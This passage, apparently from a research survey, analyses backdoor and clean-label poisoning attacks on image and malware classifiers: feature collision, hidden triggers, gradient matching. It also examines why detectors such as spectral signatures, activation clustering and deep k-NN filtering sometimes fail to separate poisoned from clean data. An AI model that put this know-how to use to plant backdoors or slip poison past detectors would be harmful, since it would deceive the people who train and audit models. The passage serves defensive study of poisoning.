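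A weak trigger feature is a less convincing explanation for fully trained networks. In the same series of experiments, SIG succeeded on 93.3% of triggered test pictures when 5% of the target class was poisoned and on 99.9% when 20% was, so these networks had clearly learned the pattern. But a high success rate on test pictures doesn't guarantee a large gap among the poisoned training pictures, because the trigger and class interact.

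Qi and colleagues give a more favorable view of separability. In their plots of several poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoned and clean pictures with the target label consistently form two clusters, and they count label-consistent poisoning among attacks of this family. A separate cluster of label-consistent poison would show that poisoned and clean pictures can separate even when every picture is correctly labeled. It would not show that the trigger alone caused the separation, because the attacker also altered the poisoned pictures in other ways.

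Their plots are consistent with the small distance, since they use t-SNE, which can reveal very small gaps. The clean-label poison in the rotation experiments also lay next to the target class's clean pictures. Most likely, clean-label poison can form its own group, but closer to the target class than dirty-label poison usually does.

### When a detector finds nothing

Huang and colleagues tested a clean-label attack against the spectral signature and found no outliers among the poisoned inputs. They also tested a dirty-label version of the attack, with 1% poison, and found no clear distinction between poisoned and clean inputs. The poisoned pictures in that version belonged to other classes, so the absence of source residue can't fully explain the clean-label result.

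Huang and colleagues use an unusual trigger, a faint change, different for each picture, that makes even a network without a backdoor more likely to predict the target class. In one test on CIFAR-10, a clean network assigned 74.8% of pictures with such changes to the target class, and a poisoned network assigned 99.9%. With an ordinary BadNets patch, the figures were 0.5% and 99.9%. Their trigger evidently works largely through features that the network already associates with the target. It may just make a picture from the target class look more typical of that class, so there is little reason to expect a separate trigger feature, whatever the labels.

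How they ran the detector may also matter. According to their description, they used clean data to find the direction of greatest variation, then scored each input along it. The poisoned inputs therefore can't pull that direction toward themselves, as they can in the original method, so the lack of outliers is weaker evidence about the gap than it would be there.

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, a detector again failed on correctly labeled poison, this time in a malware classifier. Activation clustering split the benign apps into two groups with silhouette scores between 0.11 and 0.13, whether or not the training set contained poison. The paper suggests three reasons: the labels were correct, the backdoor protected only selected malware, and both classes were highly varied.

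The results give some support to the third reason. The malware class contained no poison, but it split into groups of 4% and 96% with silhouette scores of 0.34 to 0.36, which would count as a strong sign of poisoning under activation clustering. Natural variety can evidently produce a more suspicious split than this attack did. The other two reasons are untested, and separating them would require experiments using the same trigger with wrong labels and an unselective trigger with correct labels.

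Another, simpler problem is that only 0.1% of the benign apps were poisoned, or roughly 100 out of 90,000. In the poisoned networks, the smaller of the two benign groups always held at least 26% of the apps, more than 23,000. Even if every poisoned app had fallen into that group, they would have made up less than half a percent of it. The algorithm was dividing the apps by something else, and 100 apps could have formed a tight cluster without much effect on the split or the average silhouette score. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the poison lacked a gap, and even weaker evidence that matching labels removed it.

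### Correct and incorrect labels in one training set

In Yang and colleagues' "mixed-label" attack, triggered pictures from the chosen source classes get the target label, and triggered pictures from the other classes keep their own. The correctly labeled pictures therefore serve as cover images, as in Tang and colleagues' source-specific backdoor, rather than as poison, as in SIG. The pictures given the target label still belong to other classes, so they keep all their source features.

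Yang and colleagues report that the mixed-label attack is substantially harder to detect than an ordinary dirty-label attack. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that cover images reduce separation, but Yang and colleagues' result is not a measurement of separation. The detectors they study examine a trained network without its training set, and many look for a class that the network can be made to predict unusually easily. Cover images could make that class harder to find even if the activations of the poisoned training images stayed just as far from those of clean images.

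A different training mixture would test the cause of the gap more directly. It would contain equal numbers of stickered stop signs and stickered speed-limit signs, all labeled "speed limit", alongside clean signs of both kinds. One network would train on all four groups, with the same trigger on both stickered groups. The distance from clean to stickered speed-limit signs would give the trigger term, and the distance between the two stickered groups would give the residue. The stickered speed-limit signs would probably change the network very little, since it could classify them without the sticker, so the result might also be close to that of ordinary dirty-label poisoning. Read literally, Yang and colleagues' recipe already includes some triggered pictures of the target class, because that class is one of those whose triggered pictures keep their labels.

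## Clean-label poisoning that imports source-class features

A person looking at a correctly labeled poisoned picture sees the target class, but the network's activations may resemble those of another class. For example, many small pixel changes can move a speed-limit sign's activation in among those of stop signs while the sign still looks normal. Unlike SIG, which only adds a pattern, this kind of poison is designed to have source-class features. These features are not a source residue in the strict sense, because the picture's true class is the target class and the attacker added the features by changing its pixels.

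### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced this idea, called feature collision, for an attack without a trigger. The attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular test picture without altering it, for example a photograph $x_s$ of a stop sign. Starting from a genuine speed-limit sign $x_t$, the attacker looks for the picture

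$$p=\arg\min_x\ \lVert h(x)-h(x_s)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_t\rVert^2$$

The activation term favors pictures that the network represents similarly to the stop sign. The pixel term favors pictures that still look like the original speed-limit sign, so a person would label them "speed limit". The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Shafahi and colleagues call the test picture the "target" and the class they want the network to assign to it the "base" class. In backdoor terminology, their base class is the target class, and their target is a picture from the source class.

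The simplest experiment in "Poison Frogs!" retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network to tell dogs from fish. The training set contained 1,801 images, one of them poisoned. In 1,099 runs, each targeting a different test picture, the network misclassified the target every time. Accuracy on other test pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

The feature extractor was frozen, so training couldn't change the poisoned image's activation and could fit its label only by changing the last layer. This rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. The chosen test image lay close to the poison and ended up on the same side of the boundary. The success rate was perfect partly because the training set was small enough for the last layer, with its 2,048 weights, to fit every training image, including the poison.

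### Hiding the trigger

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) applied feature collision to inputs with a trigger. Their poisoned pictures look like ordinary speed-limit signs but have activations close to those of stop signs with stickers. No training picture contains the sticker, so inspecting the data doesn't reveal it. They limited the change to any pixel value to 16, on a scale of 0 to 255, instead of using a pixel term. They also matched the poison to many pictures with the sticker in different places, so that the backdoor would work on new triggered pictures.

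They tested the attack on ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and again retrained only the last layer. With 100 poisoned pictures and 800 clean ones in the target class, accuracy on triggered source-class pictures fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. When they instead used mislabeled source pictures with a visible trigger, accuracy fell to 42.4%. The two kinds of poison should have similar effects if their activations match, because those activations are the last layer's only input.

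If the match were perfect, the poison would lie as far from clean speed-limit signs as stickered stop signs do. In this network, most of that gap probably comes from the difference between the classes. The frozen layers were never trained on the poison, so they couldn't learn a strong response to the sticker, and before the attack the classifier still recognized nearly all the triggered source pictures. The experiment therefore shows that source-class features can produce a gap without a learned trigger feature, but not that they do so in an ordinary backdoor, where the feature extractor is also trained.

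The gap can still be hard to find. Saha and colleagues used the spectral signature defense to remove 135 of the 900 pictures with the target label. For eight of the ten pairs, it removed none of the 100 poisoned pictures, and for the other two it removed 55 and 8. Choosing 135 pictures at random would have removed about 15 poisoned ones. The poisoned pictures were evidently closer to the average than most clean pictures were, along the direction in which the target class varied most.

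Saha and colleagues attribute this to the small separation between poisoned and clean target images. But they also report that the poisoned images lie close to triggered source images, most of which were on the source side of the original decision boundary, so there should be some gap in the direction that separates the classes. The target class probably had enough natural variation that another direction dominated the spectral signature.

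### Neighbors with another label

A picture's neighbors in activation space can be evidence of imported features, and finding them doesn't require the direction of greatest variation. The altered speed-limit sign, for example, has stop signs around it. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses these neighbors to filter the training set. For each training picture, the defense finds the $k$ pictures with the nearest penultimate activations and removes the training picture if its label isn't the most common among them.

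Peri and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10 against feature collision and convex polytope, a related attack that surrounds the chosen test picture with several poisoned ones. Every set of poison in these tests had succeeded without a defense. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable when the attacker knows the network.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures removed | Clean pictures removed | Attacks prevented |
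|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Convex polytope | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |

A simpler defense removed the 1% of each class farthest from the class average. Each set had 50 poisoned pictures in a class of about 5,000, so this quota was large enough to include them all, but the defense caught only 395 of the 800 feature-collision pictures. Many of the poisoned pictures were evidently no farther from their class average than some clean pictures, but they were unusual in which other pictures lay nearby.

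The number of neighbors, $k$, has to be large enough that a group of poisoned pictures can't outvote the clean ones around it. Peri and colleagues found that detection worked best when $k$ was between one and two times the number of pictures in a class. The defense became less successful when the source class had fewer than 70% as many pictures as the others, but duplicating that class's pictures restored the defense's performance.

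Peri and colleagues measured the neighbors in networks first trained on clean data, so these results describe activations before the network trains on the poison. Such a network has learned no response to the trigger. If an ordinary speed-limit sign had a sticker on it, the network would place it among other speed-limit signs, unless the sticker hid so much of the sign that it resembled something else. With speed-limit signs as neighbors, the poisoned picture would match their label, and the defense would keep it.

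Measuring the neighbors in the poisoned network might not help. Even if the sticker moved those signs far from the clean ones, their nearest neighbors could be other stickered speed-limit signs with the same label. The defense would then miss them, because it detects pictures whose labels disagree with their neighbors' labels. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well on attacks that don't produce the clustering it relies on. They also didn't test any attack with a trigger, so their detection rates don't directly apply to hidden-trigger poison, though the same disagreement between labels should often be present there.

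### Learning the source class from the poison

In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pixel changes themselves contain features of the source class. They used photographs of ten volunteers, with everyday objects such as sunglasses as triggers. The attack was meant to make the network mistake one volunteer for another when the first wore the trigger.

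The poison was made by gradient matching, which *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) had adapted to hidden triggers. Gradient matching alters target-class pictures so that training on them changes the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on triggered source-class pictures with the target label would. It doesn't require the poison to have particular activations.

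For the test, Dao and colleagues removed every photograph of the source person from the training set, relabeled the poisoned photographs of the target person as the source person, and trained a new model. With traffic signs, this would mean labeling the altered speed-limit signs "stop" and training without any real stop signs. The new model classified 75% of the removed photographs as the source person, counting only predictions made with at least 85% confidence.

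The pixel changes must therefore have contained features that help identify the source person, since the relabeled photographs showed someone else. The removed photographs didn't include the trigger, so trigger features alone can't explain the result. When the researchers magnified the pixel changes, they could also see the trigger's shape, which suggests that the poison contained features of both the person and the trigger.

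As a control, they tested the model on 200 unrelated celebrity faces. It identified none of them as the source person, so it was not giving that label to every unfamiliar face. Photographs of a new volunteer would have been a stricter control, because celebrity photographs probably differ from the volunteers' in camera and setting. The researchers also allowed pixel changes of up to 32 for this test, twice the largest limit in their main comparison of attacks, so poison with fainter changes might contain less of the source person.

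The new model's initial weights also matter. Dao and colleagues write that they trained it from scratch, but their appendix lists networks pretrained on 3.31 million photographs of faces as the general starting point. If they used a pretrained network here, the model already had detailed face features, and the pixel changes only had to activate the right ones.

The 75% is evidence about what the poisoned pictures contain, but it doesn't show how the attacked network, usually called the victim model, represents them. In the new model, the imported features predicted the label, so training favored using them. In the victim model's training data, the same pictures have the target person's label, while real photographs of the source person have a different one. The victim model might keep responding to the imported features and use something else to fit the labels, or it might learn to stop responding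 to them in the poisoned pictures. The source person's share of its activations could therefore be much larger or smaller than 75%.

Dao and colleagues also plotted the activations of a victim model. Some of the poisoned pictures lay close to triggered photographs of the source person, but others did not. Because the triggered photographs had moved toward the target class, even the poisoned pictures close to them may not have stayed near clean photographs of the source person.

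### When the feature extractor also trains

A feature collision depends on the particular network that computes the activations. If training on the poison updates all of that network's layers, the altered speed-limit sign may no longer produce activations like those of a stop sign.

Shafahi and colleagues altered a picture of a frog so that its activation collided with that of an airplane. They then trained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, starting from pretrained weights. The frog's activation moved back among those of other frogs, while the airplane's stayed among those of other airplanes. The last layer's decision boundary barely moved. They conclude that training corrected the flaws in the early layers that had made the collision possible.

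The result was different when the attack used about 50 poisoned frog images, each with a faint copy of the airplane blended in. The frog images then shared real content with the airplane, which made them harder for training to separate from it. In successful attacks, the airplane's activation moved in among those of the frogs. The same kind of attack succeeded about 60% of the time with birds and dogs.

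The poison and the test picture can therefore remain similar without the poison being separated from the rest of the target class. When both end up among the frogs, a defender looking for frogs with unusual activations may find nothing. In the frozen dog-and-fish network, by contrast, neither picture's activations could change, so the poison stayed close to the chosen test picture.

Hidden-trigger poison also becomes less effective when more layers are retrained. Saha and colleagues matched activations at an earlier layer, then retrained either the last layer or the last three. The network correctly classified 50.4% of triggered source pictures after retraining one layer and 64.6% after retraining three, though it still misclassified many of them.

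Training from scratch is a harder test, because the victim model doesn't begin with the features that the attacker used. Souri and colleagues compared attacks on three kinds of network trained this way on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned. On average, Saha and colleagues' method succeeded on 4.09% of source images with the trigger, and gradient matching succeeded on 80.47%.

The low figure for Saha and colleagues' method suggests that the original collision usually doesn't persist, but it doesn't measure activations. The poison could return to the target class, as the single frog did, or it could keep some source-class features that new triggered pictures don't share closely enough for the attack to work.

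The success of gradient matching also doesn't show that the resemblance survives, since the method is designed to change the weights and can do so without it. Souri and colleagues also spread the poison over all ten classes, leaving every label correct, and the attack still succeeded 41.9% of the time. If a tenth of those 500 pictures belonged to the target class, only about 50 did. In a separate experiment, poisoning 50 target-class pictures gave a success rate of 24.7%. The pictures from other classes may therefore have contributed, and they can't have done so by combining source-class features with the target label.

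In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), Dao, Doan and Wong give some evidence that matching activations can work when the whole network trains. They fine-tuned every layer of pretrained networks on pictures of animals, using a tennis ball or a phone as the trigger. Saha and colleagues' attack, which matches individual pictures, succeeded 1.1% of the time with the ball and 0.1% with the phone. A version that matched the average activation of the poison to that of triggered source pictures reached 57.5% and 30.1%. Some useful similarity between the poison and the triggered pictures probably survived fine-tuning, but the networks started with pretrained features, and the success rates don't show where the poison's activations ended up.

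The imported features may also be specific to one kind of network. When Dao and colleagues made gradient-matching poison using one architecture and tested it on another, it succeeded at most 2.4% of the time, compared with 81.5% when both were an 18-layer ResNet. Poison made using four architectures worked much better across all of them, so the pixel changes can contain features that several networks respond to. The relabeling test doesn't show how widely its features transfer, because the attacker and the victim use the same architecture in that study's general settings.

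Detection results from the earlier study suggest that the poison can remain separable after fine-tuning. In one attack on the face-recognition network, the spectral signature removed 97.3% of the poison, along with 19.8% of the clean pictures, and stopped the attack. Activation clustering removed 62.2% of the poison without reducing the attack's 99.7% success rate, and SCAn removed none. Dao and colleagues think that a small subset of the poison causes most of the attack's effect, which would explain why removing more than half of the poison made no difference. The spectral signature's success shows that most of the poison stood out in that network, but features of the source person, features of the trigger and other effects of the pixel changes could all have contributed.

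A better measurement would compare the activations of each poisoned picture and its unaltered original in the same victim model. The difference would isolate the effect of the pixel changes, and its direction would show whether they still move the picture toward the source class. Repeating the comparison during training from scratch would show whether the network ever represents the imported features and, if so, whether it later loses them.
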